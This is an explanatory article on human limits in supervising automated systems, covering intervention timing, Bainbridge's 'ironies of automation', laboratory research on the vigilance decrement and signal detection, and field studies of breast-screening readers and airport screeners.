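# Human limits on supervising automation: vigilance decrement, takeover time and machine speed

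## What supervising an automated system asks of a person

Supervising automation means overseeing a machine or program that runs by itself and stepping in when it goes wrong. Airline pilots supervise autopilots, control-room operators supervise chemical plants and power stations, and a growing number of drivers supervise cars that steer and brake on their own. Those who assign this job assume that the person given it can do it. Psychologists have tested parts of that assumption since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth studied how well people kept watch over a radar screen. Later researchers measured how quickly people take back control of a vehicle and how well they check a machine's work.

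In his essay *Automation*, the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the supervisor's role into six functions: planning the operation, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from experience. Definitions written for AI systems tend to be narrower. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), the EU's own data protection authority, defines oversight as at least one person monitoring a system's operations, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on human involvement in AI systems, uses a stricter definition, under which an overseer must be prepared for the task and able to reduce the system's risks substantially. This excludes a person who watches the screen but cannot change the outcome.

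### Five jobs under one name

A person watching an automated system for faults has to notice, without a prompt, when a system that usually works correctly goes wrong. Taking over on request is a different job because the system signals when it can no longer handle the situation. The person, who may have been reading until then, resumes control.

When a person must approve actions beforehand, the system proposes an action and waits for the person to agree. The main distinction in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* is between this role, in which a person is a necessary link in every decision (engineers call this "in the loop"), and monitoring a process that would run anyway ("on the loop"). The paper uses the term "human oversight" only for monitoring. It also allows that a monitor who can actually see what is happening and intervene may protect people better than an approver who agrees to everything.

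Stopping a system takes the least knowledge. Anyone can press the red button on an escalator without knowing how to run it. But giving a person this job only makes sense if the system is safe once stopped, which an aircraft in flight is not.

Reviewing afterwards usually comes too late for the case under review. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) reports a three-month study of tutors who read students' conversations with an AI system and gave structured feedback on its answers. By the time a tutor finds a wrong answer, the student has already read it, but the correction may keep the next student from getting the same answer. The paper calls this kind of review asynchronous oversight and distinguishes it from anticipatory oversight, in which people set limits on a system before it runs or between runs.

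One person often holds several of these jobs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a radiologist who overrides a diagnostic system's output on particular patients and also reports the pattern of errors to the people responsible for the system. It is still useful to distinguish the jobs, because people fail at them for different reasons. Watchers have trouble with long quiet stretches. Those who must take over or press the button fail when a fault moves too fast for them to respond. Approvers and reviewers fail when they have too much to check in the time available, even though they may have all the skill they need.

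### The four steps and the intervention window

*Keeping an Eye on AI* models oversight as a loop of monitoring, deciding and intervening, after which the overseer checks what the intervention did. When analyzing timing, it helps to split monitoring in two, because a person can notice a change before understanding what it means. An intervention then has four steps: the person notices a sign of trouble, understands what is going wrong, decides what to do, and acts.

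The intervention window is the time between the moment when someone could first notice a fault and the moment when nobody can prevent the harm any longer. An intervention can succeed only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act ≤ intervention window.

The left-hand side is the latency of the human response, the delay between an event and an effective response. Meeting the condition is necessary for success but not sufficient, because a person can complete all four steps in time and still choose the wrong action.

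Suppose an automatic garage door starts to close on a bicycle that a child has left on the threshold. The door will reach the bicycle in 9 seconds and the motor needs 1 second to stop, so the owner has 8 seconds to press the button on the remote control. An attentive owner needs 5 seconds: 2 to notice that the door is moving, 1 to see the bicycle, 1 to decide to stop the door and 1 to press the button. If the owner is unloading shopping and does not look up for the first 4 seconds, the total rises to 9 and the door hits the bicycle. If a faster motor brings the door to the bicycle in 4 seconds and still needs 1 second to stop, the owner has only 3 seconds and will be too late even while watching the door. Paying closer attention would not solve this, but a light beam across the threshold that stops the motor when something blocks it would.

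A system that waits for approval before acting leaves the person time to intervene, so the constraint is how many decisions they can properly review in a given time. Someone who needs 3 minutes for each case can review 20 an hour. If 60 arrive in an hour, either the queue grows or the reviewer spends only a minute on each.

### Levels of driving automation

Much of the evidence on timing comes from cars. The standards bodies ISO and SAE International define six levels of driving automation in *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which SAE publishes as J3016. At Level 2 the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions and the driver may look away, but must resume control when the car issues a takeover request. The car keeps driving for "at least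 several seconds" after the request. At Level 4 nobody has to take over, because the car can bring itself to a safe stop when it cannot go on. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety agency NHTSA, describes the occupant's role at Level 4 as "you ride".

A Level 2 driver's job is to watch for faults, and a Level 3 driver's job is to take over on request. The levels describe the driver's intended role, regardless of what the driver actually does. Under the ISO and SAE definitions, a driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the driver's role.

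These roles are spreading. In November 2026 Mercedes-Benz won German approval to extend its driving assistance from motorways to city streets (Milwaukee Sun, *Mercedes gets approval for assisted driving on city streets*). Volkswagen has begun Level 3 tests in the Chinese city of Hefei and aims to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). The Chinese carmaker BYD has a permit to test Level 3 at up to 120 km/h (TechNode, 2026, *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h*). At that speed a car travels 33 metres for every second the driver takes to respond. Cars with no supervising driver on board carry passengers on the Las Vegas Strip, and Walford (2026, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*) describes robotaxi fleets growing on three continents.

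### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why supervising an automated system is difficult. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable, she argued, will automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection for which nobody may have planned any support. Bainbridge put these tasks into two groups: monitoring the automatic system, and taking over (or calling someone more experienced) when it fails.

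Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade while the automation is in control. When experienced operators move a plant from one state to another, they make few adjustments and the output goes smoothly to its new level. Novices overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching the automation may be a novice again. Knowledge also fades, because people most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. When an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong with the process and unusual actions are needed, so the job demands more than average skill from someone whose skills have declined.

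Bainbridge also pointed out that understanding the state of a plant takes time. Operators who run a plant by hand have a mental picture of its present state and where it is heading, and they might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it. Someone who must take over suddenly doesn't have that time, and either acts on very little information or uses the intervention window to gather more. Automatic control can also shorten that window. A controller that keeps compensating for a developing fault holds the readings steady, so the trend may not show until it is too late to control.

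Citing Mackworth's experiments, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. She concluded that watching for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible" and that automatic alarms have to do it, which raises the question of who notices when the alarms stop working. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

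Bainbridge also argued that even an attentive operator can face "an impossible task". If a computer decides faster than the operator, using more variables and more exact criteria, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. At best, the operator can judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the plant uses a computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, that judgement is a poor guide to which decisions to accept.

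She still saw a role for human supervisors. She thought manual shutdown works if the process can keep running for several minutes while the operator finds out what is happening. For somewhat faster failures, responses practised on a realistic simulator can give the operator more time, and controlling the process by hand for part of each shift would maintain the operator's skills. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response, however much it cost. If engineers could not supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

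In the paper, Bainbridge argued from other people's studies and reported no experiment of her own. Part of the paper's reputation comes from later accidents that seem to fit her argument. Barry Strauch (2017), retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, discussed several of them in a tribute also called *Ironies of Automation*, and judged that the problems she raised were still unresolved. Such accidents are weaker support than they look, because nobody investigates the cases where the operator caught the fault.

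### Hard duties and impossible ones

Strauch restated Bainbridge's half-hour claim more mildly. Instead of "impossible", he wrote that long monitoring is limited and likely to become "increasingly ineffective". Anyone who assigns responsibility needs to know which of them is right. A lookout who catches eight faults in ten during the first half-hour and seven in ten during the second has become worse at a job that is still possible, but the owner of the fast garage door has a job that nobody with those reaction times could do.

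The psychologists Benjamin Sharpe and Ian Tyndall, in *Designing for human attention*, call perfect sustained attention "theoretically impossible", arguing in part that attention rises and falls several times a second. They may well be right, but most supervisory duties don't require perfect attention. A hospital or an airline needs to know whether a person will catch enough of the faults soon enough, and a dip lasting a fraction of a second seldom determines whether they will.

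The principle "ought implies can", which philosophers usually trace to Immanuel Kant, says that a person has a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. If the principle holds, a rule that makes someone answerable for an intervention no human could complete in time creates no genuine duty. It therefore matters what "able" means, and what laws such as the EU's AI Act, which requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, ask of people. Both questions depend on how people perform when tested.

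The measurements come from very different settings. In a laboratory, volunteers watch for rare signals or monitor a simulated machine. The experimenter planted every signal and therefore knows exactly what they missed, but the tasks are artificial. Sharpe and Tyndall warn that traditional vigilance tasks often reduce the work to simple detection, with limited relevance to real occupations. The volunteers may have had an hour's practice where a professional has had years, and no one gets hurt if they fail. Driving simulators are closer to the real task and keep the experimenter's control, but participants know that they are in a study and that no crash can injure them.

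Field studies follow people at their actual work, where the stakes are real and a true fault may occur once in hundreds of cases. Because nobody planted those faults, researchers often cannot tell how many the workers missed. Road trials and vehicle records show what drivers do in traffic, but emergencies, which matter most, are too rare there to yield many measurements. Accident reports and case records can reconstruct a single failure second by second, but they leave out the successful rescues needed to calculate a rate. A laboratory study can therefore find a steep decline where a field study finds none, and both can be correct about the people and the task they measured.

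## Laboratory experiments on watching for rare events

Bainbridge took her half-hour limit from research that began during the Second World War, when Royal Air Force observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for the blips that marked German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, recounts that the observers had extensive training and good reason to do well, but missed more blips the longer they watched. The RAF asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he built a simpler version of the job in a laboratory.

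### Mackworth's clock test

Mackworth's volunteers sat alone and watched a 6-inch pointer move around a plain white circle, one step every second. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, and the volunteer had to press a key. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* reports 12 of these double jumps in 20 minutes, or about one in every hundred movements.

In the main version, the watch lasted two hours. The Cambridge psychologist Donald Broadbent writes in *Perception and Communication* (1958) that the volunteers did considerably better in the first half-hour than in any of the other three. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy had fallen by about 10 percent after 30 minutes and then declined more gradually over the rest of the session. Mackworth found a similar pattern with a simulated radar screen and with a listening task. When the RAF compared its records of submarine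 detections with how long the observers had been on watch, efficiency seemed to drop just as quickly in the air. The hit rate can't be calculated from those records because nobody knows how many submarines the observers missed.

Later experiments confirmed the decline many times and showed that it starts early. The National Academies chapter reports that performance usually stops falling 20 to 35 minutes into the watch, with at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes. People often still detect many of the signals after that. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field by Klein and Feltmate (2025), redraws three curves from different laboratories, each with about 30 signals an hour. In one, the hit rate falls from nearly 85% to about 75%. In the other two, it starts at around 70% and ends slightly above 50%. An observer who misses almost half the signals may be useless as the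 only safeguard on a dangerous machine, but none of these curves supports Bainbridge's phrase "humanly impossible".

Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. When two men took alternate half-hours, each came back from his rest at full efficiency. In another test, a volunteer watched for the full two hours but received a telephone call after one hour asking him to do even better. His performance returned to its starting level, then declined again over the next half-hour. Shalev notes that having to listen for the phone made volunteers somewhat worse overall. Volunteers stayed efficient for the whole two hours if they heard over a loudspeaker, after each signal, whether they had caught or missed it. So did volunteers who took Benzedrine, an amphetamine, while dummy tablets had no effect.

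Mackworth gave some volunteers a second display showing an aircraft and told them to be especially alert when it crossed a danger zone, but their performance declined just as much as that of volunteers who had no such warning. Klein and Feltmate conclude that urging people to be attentive has no effect, which is a little too strong, since the telephone call was also a form of urging. One difference is that the call came from another person in the middle of the task, whereas the volunteers with the second display had to remind themselves. Having someone else in the room also seems to help. A later experimenter, Fraser, failed to find the usual decline on the clock test and wondered whether his own presence was responsible. He then tested people on a different watching task with and without him in the room, and they did much better when he was there.

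### Missing signals or declining to report them

Mackworth's main measure was the hit rate. *Beyond detection rate*, a recent paper on the decrement, argues that the hit rate alone cannot show why performance declined. A person may report fewer signals because they have become worse at recognising them or more reluctant to say they saw one.

Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by also counting false alarms. It assumes that every event gives the observer some amount of evidence for a signal. Signals give more on average, but the amount varies, so a faint signal can give less evidence than an odd-looking non-signal. The amounts for signals and non-signals form two overlapping bell curves. The observer reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold called the response criterion. Discriminability, or d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard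 deviations.

An experimenter can calculate both from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The criterion c is 0 when an observer favours neither answer, and it rises as the observer demands more evidence before reporting a signal.

Suppose a factory inspector catches 85% of faulty parts in the first half-hour and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. The z values are 1.04 and −1.64, so d′ is 2.68 and c is 0.30. In the second half-hour, the inspector catches 70% of faulty parts and wrongly rejects 2% of good ones. The z values are now 0.52 and −2.05, so d′ is 2.58 and c is 0.76. The inspector can still tell good parts from bad almost as well as before, but has mainly become more cautious about rejecting parts.

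That caution may be sensible. In a batch of 10,000 parts with 10 faulty ones, an inspector using the early standard would catch 8 or 9 faults and throw out about 500 good parts. Using the later standard, the inspector would catch 7 and throw out about 200. A maker of cheap light bulbs would probably prefer the later standard, while a maker of heart valves would probably prefer the earlier one.

The psychologists Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett raised another possibility in 1963, that the observer may not be looking. If the inspector keeps to the original standard but daydreams through a fifth of the parts and lets all of those pass, the hit rate drops to 68% and the false alarm rate to 4%. The formulas then give a lower d′ and a higher c, although neither has changed for the parts the inspector examined.

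| The inspector's performance | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half-hour | 85% | 5% | 2.68 | 0.30 |
| Later, demanding more evidence | 70% | 2% | 2.58 | 0.76 |
| Later, daydreaming a fifth of the time | 68% | 4% | 2.22 | 0.64 |

### The dispute over what declines

Broadbent was among the first to apply this theory to long watches. In experiments published in 1963 and 1965, he and Margaret Gregory asked people to look or listen for faint signals and to say how confident they were. They found that d′ did not fall over time and that observers became more cautious. Klein and Feltmate point out that the hit rate didn't decline in the 1963 study either, so that study had no vigilance decrement to explain.

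Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. Their volunteers watched a clock hand that moved smoothly but occasionally paused for an instant. Their d′ fell as the watch went on, even when they had to choose among fixed answers, which prevented reluctance to report a signal from affecting the result.

In 1979 Raja Parasuraman proposed a way to reconcile the two camps. After sorting earlier studies by the kind of task, he concluded that d′ falls only when events come quickly and the observer has to compare each one with a standard held in memory. He then tested the idea with sounds. Some volunteers listened to bursts of noise for a tone hidden inside one of them, which requires no memory of earlier bursts. Others heard a series of tones and had to notice when one was slightly louder than the rest. The sounds came either 15 or 30 times a minute for 45 minutes.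 Hits and false alarms declined in all four groups, as they would if everyone became more cautious, but d′ fell only in the group comparing loudness at the faster rate.

In 1995, Judi See and colleagues challenged this answer by combining 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, covering 138 experimental conditions. They measured how far discriminability fell from the first period of each watch to the last, relative to the unexplained variation in the scores. The average effect was 0.73 and the median 0.55. Discriminability fell in the great majority of conditions, including many in which Parasuraman's rule predicted no loss. They concluded that observers do become worse at telling signals from non-signals in a wide range of tasks.

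Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that much of this loss could be an illusion. Many recent watching tasks are so short or easy that people make almost no false alarms. An observer who becomes more cautious should make fewer hits and fewer false alarms, but a false alarm rate already close to zero can barely fall. Only the hit rate drops, so the formula gives a lower value for discriminability. If the inspector's hit rate falls from 85% to 70% while the recorded false alarm rate stays at 0.5%, the calculated d′ drops from 3.61 to 3.10.

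To test this, the researchers showed people a stream of words and asked them to respond to any that named a four-legged creature. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. For the other group, they included some creatures without four legs, which were easier to mistake for targets. When the researchers analysed all the responses together, both groups seemed to lose discriminability. When they analysed only responses to creatures, with or without four legs, that loss disappeared but the increase in caution remained.

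Fraulini and colleagues replied to the 2016 paper in 2017 with several theoretical and methodological objections. Klein and Feltmate agree that the paper left out large parts of the literature, and they think rejecting discriminability losses entirely is unwarranted. But they accept its warning about low false alarm rates, which other evidence supports. In a large 2021 study, Luna and colleagues found an apparent loss only in participants whose false alarm rate was already near zero. The See analysis therefore needs repeating with methods that avoid this problem, as Klein and Feltmate recommend.

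A newer method avoids some of these difficulties by varying signal strength. Researchers plot how often a person reports a signal against how strong it is. A more cautious observer needs a stronger signal before responding, which shifts the whole curve to the right. The curve is less steep when the observer is worse at telling signals from non-signals. Lapses of attention lower the top of the curve, because an inattentive person misses even the most obvious signals.

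McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared such curves from the first and last parts of a watch by 99 young adults and found all three changes, in caution, lapses and discriminability. Similar studies since then have also found more caution and more lapses, but have mostly not confirmed the loss of discriminability. An online replication by Gyles and colleagues (2021), *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, found decisive evidence of more lapses, strong evidence of more caution and only slight evidence of poorer discriminability. Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, reanalysed data from 553 people and found no loss of discriminability. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, a preprint, also found no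 loss, and added a fourth change, in how often people guess.

Román-Caballero and colleagues suggest that McCarley and Yamani's volunteers had to remember a standard for comparison and that this memory became less exact. If so, Parasuraman was at least partly right to emphasize memory. The most consistent finding across sixty years of this work is that people become more cautious about reporting a signal. There is also good recent evidence for lapses of attention. People probably do get worse at telling signals from non-signals in some tasks, but this loss is likely to be smaller and less common than the 1995 average implied.

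A cautious observer supervising a machine can still recognise a fault and may only need a reason to report doubtful cases. An observer whose attention has lapsed will miss an obvious fault if it is brief, but will notice it a little late if it stays on the display.

### Why performance declines

Helton and Russell (2015) write in *Rest is best* that most active researchers in the field prefer resource theory. On this view, watching for signals uses up a limited mental capacity faster than it can recover, and performance falls until the person rests.

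The theory fits how people describe the job. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003), in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, had 64 students act as quality inspectors for 50 minutes, looking for damaged parts among images that appeared 20 times a minute. Those who rated their workload afterwards put it near the top of the scale, far higher than other students rated sorting cards. The inspectors also reported more worry and distress. But people can find a task exhausting without having run out of any mental resource, and forcing oneself to continue with something dull is also unpleasant.

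Helton and Russell tested this more directly. Their volunteers watched an oval flash on a screen every 1.2 seconds and pressed a key when it appeared slightly further from the centre than usual. In the larger of two experiments, 521 students did this for about three and a half minutes, then spent nearly two minutes on one of five activities before resuming. Resource theory implies that a break helps less if it uses the same capacities as the main task. The researchers therefore predicted that students who rested completely would perform best, followed by those who remembered letters, then those who either remembered positions or watched for a particular letter, and finally those who carried on without a break.

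The results came out in that order for both accuracy and speed. Helton and Russell measured accuracy with A′, an index of discriminability on which a perfect score is 1. It rose from 0.860 to 0.913 after a rest and fell from 0.874 to 0.831 in the group that carried on. The chance of getting one of the two predicted orders at random was 2 in 120. This is good evidence that rest helps but weaker evidence for the theory, because the three groups in the middle differed only slightly and none of their changes in accuracy was statistically significant. A′ is also an imperfect measure, since Klein and Feltmate describe simulations in which it fell when observers became more cautious, even though their true discriminability stayed the same.

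Resource theory doesn't easily explain why people can recover without resting. Mackworth's telephone call restored performance immediately, although the volunteer went straight back to the clock. Esterman and Rothlein (2019), in *Models of sustained attention*, report that the prospect of a reward eliminated the decline, and that easier tasks sometimes produce a larger decline than harder ones. A defender could answer that people keep some capacity in reserve and use it when they have a reason to, but unless researchers can measure that reserve separately, they can use it to explain almost any result. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls the theory "qualitative and vague".

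The older explanation is underload, the idea that people disengage because so little happens during a watch. This would explain why a phone call or an experimenter in the room revives them. But if it were right, giving people more to do should help, and often it doesn't. Broadbent describes a version of the clock test in which volunteers pressed one key for every ordinary step and another for every double step. Their performance still declined, even though they were busy the whole time. Speeding up events usually makes the decline worse. Helton and Russell add that their volunteers recovered most while watching a countdown on a blank screen, which is hardly more stimulating than a memory game.

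*Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (2025) reports an experiment in which 310 undergraduates pressed a key for every digit except 3 for about 10 minutes. They were interrupted 15 times and asked whether they were concentrating. Accuracy (again measured with A′, though d′ gave consistent results) fell by about 7% from the first third of the task to the last, while reported mind wandering rose by 26%. Students whose mind wandering increased more tended to lose more accuracy, with a correlation of −0.48 between the two changes.

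It is hard to say whether mind wandering lowered the students' accuracy or the other way around, since a student who is doing badly may give up and stop paying attention. Mind wandering was also modest, with the average rising from about 1.4 to 1.8 on a scale from 1 (completely on task) to 5 (completely off task). Students who said they were motivated or interested had less mind wandering and responded at a steadier pace, but their accuracy fell as much as everyone else's.

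Thomson and colleagues (2015), in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention*, argue that neither depletion nor mind wandering explains all the findings, and they combine parts of both. In their resource-control theory, a person's mental capacity stays the same during a task. Thoughts drift towards private concerns by default, and keeping them on the task takes control. That control weakens with time, so more of the capacity goes to daydreaming.

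Esterman and Rothlein point out that the theory doesn't explain why control should have a drawback. Another group of researchers has proposed that the drawback is losing the value of whatever else one could be thinking about. On this view, staying on a task feels easier when the task becomes more valuable, for instance because money is at stake. This explains the effect of rewards well, but gives no obvious reason why remembering letters during a break should help more than remembering positions.

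People reliably become more cautious about reporting signals, more reliably than they change in any other way, but none of these accounts is mainly about that. The most likely explanation is that people learn how rare the signals are. Volunteers may expect more signals than they will get and report too many at first, then report fewer to match what they have seen. Craig reviewed 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for this explanation. But Broadbent had already noticed that people who return for a second session a few days later decline again, although by then they should know how rare the signals are.

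Klein and Feltmate conclude, as Broadbent did, that no single explanation covers all of these findings and that several processes operate at once, in proportions that vary by task. That seems right given the results so far, and it means that a remedy that works in one control room may fail in another.

### What reduces the decline

Rest is the most dependable remedy for the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's half-hour breaks restored full performance on a two-hour task, and Helton and Russell's breaks of under two minutes helped on a task that lasted less than ten minutes. People need to know when the break will end, because otherwise, Helton and Russell warn, they have to keep watching for the task to restart.

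Changing the signal can work as well as changing the schedule. Fraser had people look for an unusually large circle among ordinary ones. Their performance declined over time when each circle stayed on the screen for one second, but not when it stayed for more than two. A similar experiment by Adams found no significant difference. Broadbent suggested that Adams could have missed a real difference because he tested each condition on a different group, and people vary so much in how far they decline. Broadbent's own volunteers watched twenty dials for a dangerous reading that remained until someone responded. They were as quick at the end of the session as at the beginning. Brighter and louder signals also help, and people generally do better with sounds than with sights, perhaps because they can't look away from a sound.

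Performance can be stable but still poor, however. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline in performance, but missed many signals throughout. A supervisor who measured only the change over time would have thought they were doing well.

More frequent signals raise the hit rate, and people who practise with frequent signals do better in later sessions even if signals are then rare. Some of this gain probably comes from being more willing to report a signal, which also produces more false alarms. Training can also make recognition automatic. After several hundred practice trials, volunteers tested by Fisk and Schneider performed steadily for the whole session. This result is more encouraging for a lookout who always searches for the same thing than for someone waiting for a fault that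 nobody has seen before.

Feedback kept Mackworth's volunteers efficient for longer than anything else he tried except amphetamine, but it is difficult to use outside a laboratory. Mackworth could announce misses over a loudspeaker only because he had planned every signal. In real work, anyone who could report a miss would already have a better detector than the person on watch. Employers can give accurate feedback on artificial faults that they plant. Planting faults would also make signals more frequent, but it would teach the observer that most faults are tests.

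### What volunteers at artificial tasks can show

In these experiments, researchers can change one thing at a time. If volunteers randomly assigned to take a break outperform those assigned to work without one, the break made the difference. Laboratory work is therefore good evidence about what causes people to miss faults, though it doesn't reliably predict how many a particular person will miss in a particular job.

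Signals are more common in laboratory experiments than in real work. Grier and colleagues report that signals usually make up 2% to 5% of events, and note that the proportion can be lower in practice. Mackworth's volunteers had 36 signals an hour, while the operator of a reliable plant may go months without a serious fault. Because people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, laboratory hit rates may overstate the share of faults such an operator would detect. Experiments with automation that seldom fails are closer to the operator's conditions.

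Researchers sometimes make the task less realistic to measure performance better. Calculating d′ requires a fair number of false alarms, and most people on a long watch make hardly any. Jerison recalled that the psychologist Don Norman advised him to change the experiment until people made more. Jerison refused because the change might remove what made the task a test of sustained attention.

Many modern tasks are also very short. Helton and Russell found a decline within minutes, and the 2025 study of mind wandering lasted ten minutes. Shalev considers it an open question whether a decline over minutes is the same phenomenon that Mackworth observed over an hour or more. If it isn't, some of the best-controlled recent experiments are only indirect evidence of how vigilant an operator is halfway through a shift.

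The most common objection to these experiments is that participants are bored. Students who take part for course credit have little at stake, and a reward can abolish the decline, so the experiments may partly measure a lack of motivation. But boredom with psychology experiments can't fully explain the decline, because it also appeared in RAF observers on wartime duty and appears in jumping spiders. In a 2019 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, spiders' detections fell from about 57% to 40% over roughly twelve minutes, while humans' fell from about 80% to 70% on a comparable task.

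Students may also be too young to represent people who monitor equipment for a living. Most of the volunteers in the recent experiments were around 20, and many of these workers are decades older. Robison (2022), in *A multimodal analysis of sustained attention in younger and older adults*, found that older adults kept up their attention for longer than younger adults, although some other kinds of attention decline with age.

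## Field studies of mammogram readers and baggage screeners

Few researchers have checked laboratory experiments by measuring professionals at work. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database and only four that had looked for it in real work. The main difficulty is finding out what people missed, but breast screening and airport security both make this possible. A cancer that a reader overlooks often causes symptoms later, and a registry records it. At many airports a computer adds fictional weapons to the X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices them.

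### Mammograms in England

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed a year of breast screening at 46 English centres, beginning in 2012. In that year, 360 experts examined mammograms (breast X-rays) from more than a million women. Two experts looked at each woman's images and decided whether to recall her for further tests. About one woman in a hundred had cancer. Screening found 8,761 cases, and another 2,046 were found through symptoms within three years. Software recorded the time of every decision, so the researchers knew how many cases each expert had read since their last pause of at least 20 minutes.

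The experts' rate of finding cancer did not fall significantly over 200 consecutive cases, which took most of them more than two hours. The share of women they recalled fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.99% by the 40th case and 3.24% by the 200th. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the full drop would mean 28,400 fewer unnecessary recalls. The experts also sped up, from an average of 74 seconds per woman to 55. Breaks partly reversed both changes. Recalls rose again after a 20-minute pause and were higher still at the start of a new working day.

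These trends could have appeared even if the experts read the same way throughout. If the women at the start of each batch happened to have more suspicious mammograms, recalls would fall as the batch went on. The data came from a randomised trial, which made it possible to check this. According to the trial's protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening*, both experts normally read a batch in the same order, so if they tire, they are both tired when they reach the same women. In one arm, the second expert therefore read each batch in reverse order.

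The reversed order did not help the experts find more cancers, but it separated the effect of differences between the women from the effect of time. In a batch of 35, the first woman for one expert was the last for the other. If differences between the women explained the trend, the second expert's recall rate should have risen through the batch. Instead, both experts' recall rates fell and both sped up. To check whether the pattern arose because quick, confident experts chose longer sessions, the researchers compared sessions of similar length and found the same pattern. They plotted the reversed-order comparison only for the first 60 cases, so it is weaker evidence about the later part of a long session.

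Taylor-Phillips and colleagues estimated that every five extra cases multiplied the odds of finding a cancer by 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, this compounds to a fall of about 8% in the odds, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. A 5% loss of detections is therefore quite possible, but a 25% loss, as in the steeper laboratory curves, is unlikely.

### Mammograms in Norway

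Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) did find a small loss in detection in a Norwegian study, *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches*, which covered nearly three million readings by 148 radiologists. Between the 10th and 100th cases in a batch, cancers detected fell from 4.0 to 3.8 per 1,000 readings, the false alarm rate from 5.4% to 4.6%, and the hit rate from 88.6% to 86.9%. The researchers estimated that the hit rate would fall to 82.4% by the 300th case.

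Part of this decline may have arisen because colleagues sometimes told radiologists about a suspicious case so that they could read it first. This left fewer cancers, and perhaps less obvious ones, for later in the batch. Backmann and colleagues excluded the first three cases for this reason, but the practice may have affected later cases too. They also counted a miss only if the other radiologist had flagged the same woman, so the figures omit cancers that both radiologists overlooked.

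The two studies' results are more similar than their conclusions. The English estimate implies that detections fell by 3% to 4% between the 10th and the 100th case, compared with 5% in Norway. The Norwegian hit and false alarm rates give a d′ of 2.83 at the 10th case and 2.78 at the 300th, while the response criterion rises from 0.21 to 0.46. After 300 cases, the radiologists could still tell cancers from healthy tissue almost as well, but they needed more evidence before flagging a cancer. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues interpret both studies this way, and laboratory researchers find this rise in the criterion more consistently than any other change.

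This counts as a decline in laboratory studies, but Taylor-Phillips and colleagues call it an improvement. They suggest that English readers begin a session by recalling many women with only faint signs of disease, so a slightly stricter standard mostly spares healthy women a needless recall. Readers who were already strict would miss more cancers if they made the same shift. Whether the shift is good for patients also depends on how many needless recalls are worth one earlier diagnosis, which cannot be determined from the measurements.

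### Rare targets and inserted threats

Bombs in hand luggage are far rarer than cancers in mammograms, and rare targets are harder to catch. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching through images miss a larger share of targets when few of the images contain one. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It is distinct from the vigilance decrement, which depends on how long a person has been watching, although a long watch with few targets can produce both. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes simulations of multi-camera surveillance in which people missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours, and 25% when threats were more frequent.

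Haste can be only part of the explanation. Someone who answers "nothing there" hundreds of times in a row starts to answer it quickly. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that misses dropped sharply when searchers could correct their answers, which suggests that many misses were slips that people noticed a moment too late. But Schneier, in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, reproduces the summary of an experiment in which 98% of the bags contained a target, and people raised more false alarms without giving the now-common answer "target present" any faster. The more often people expect a target, the less evidence they seem to require before reporting one.

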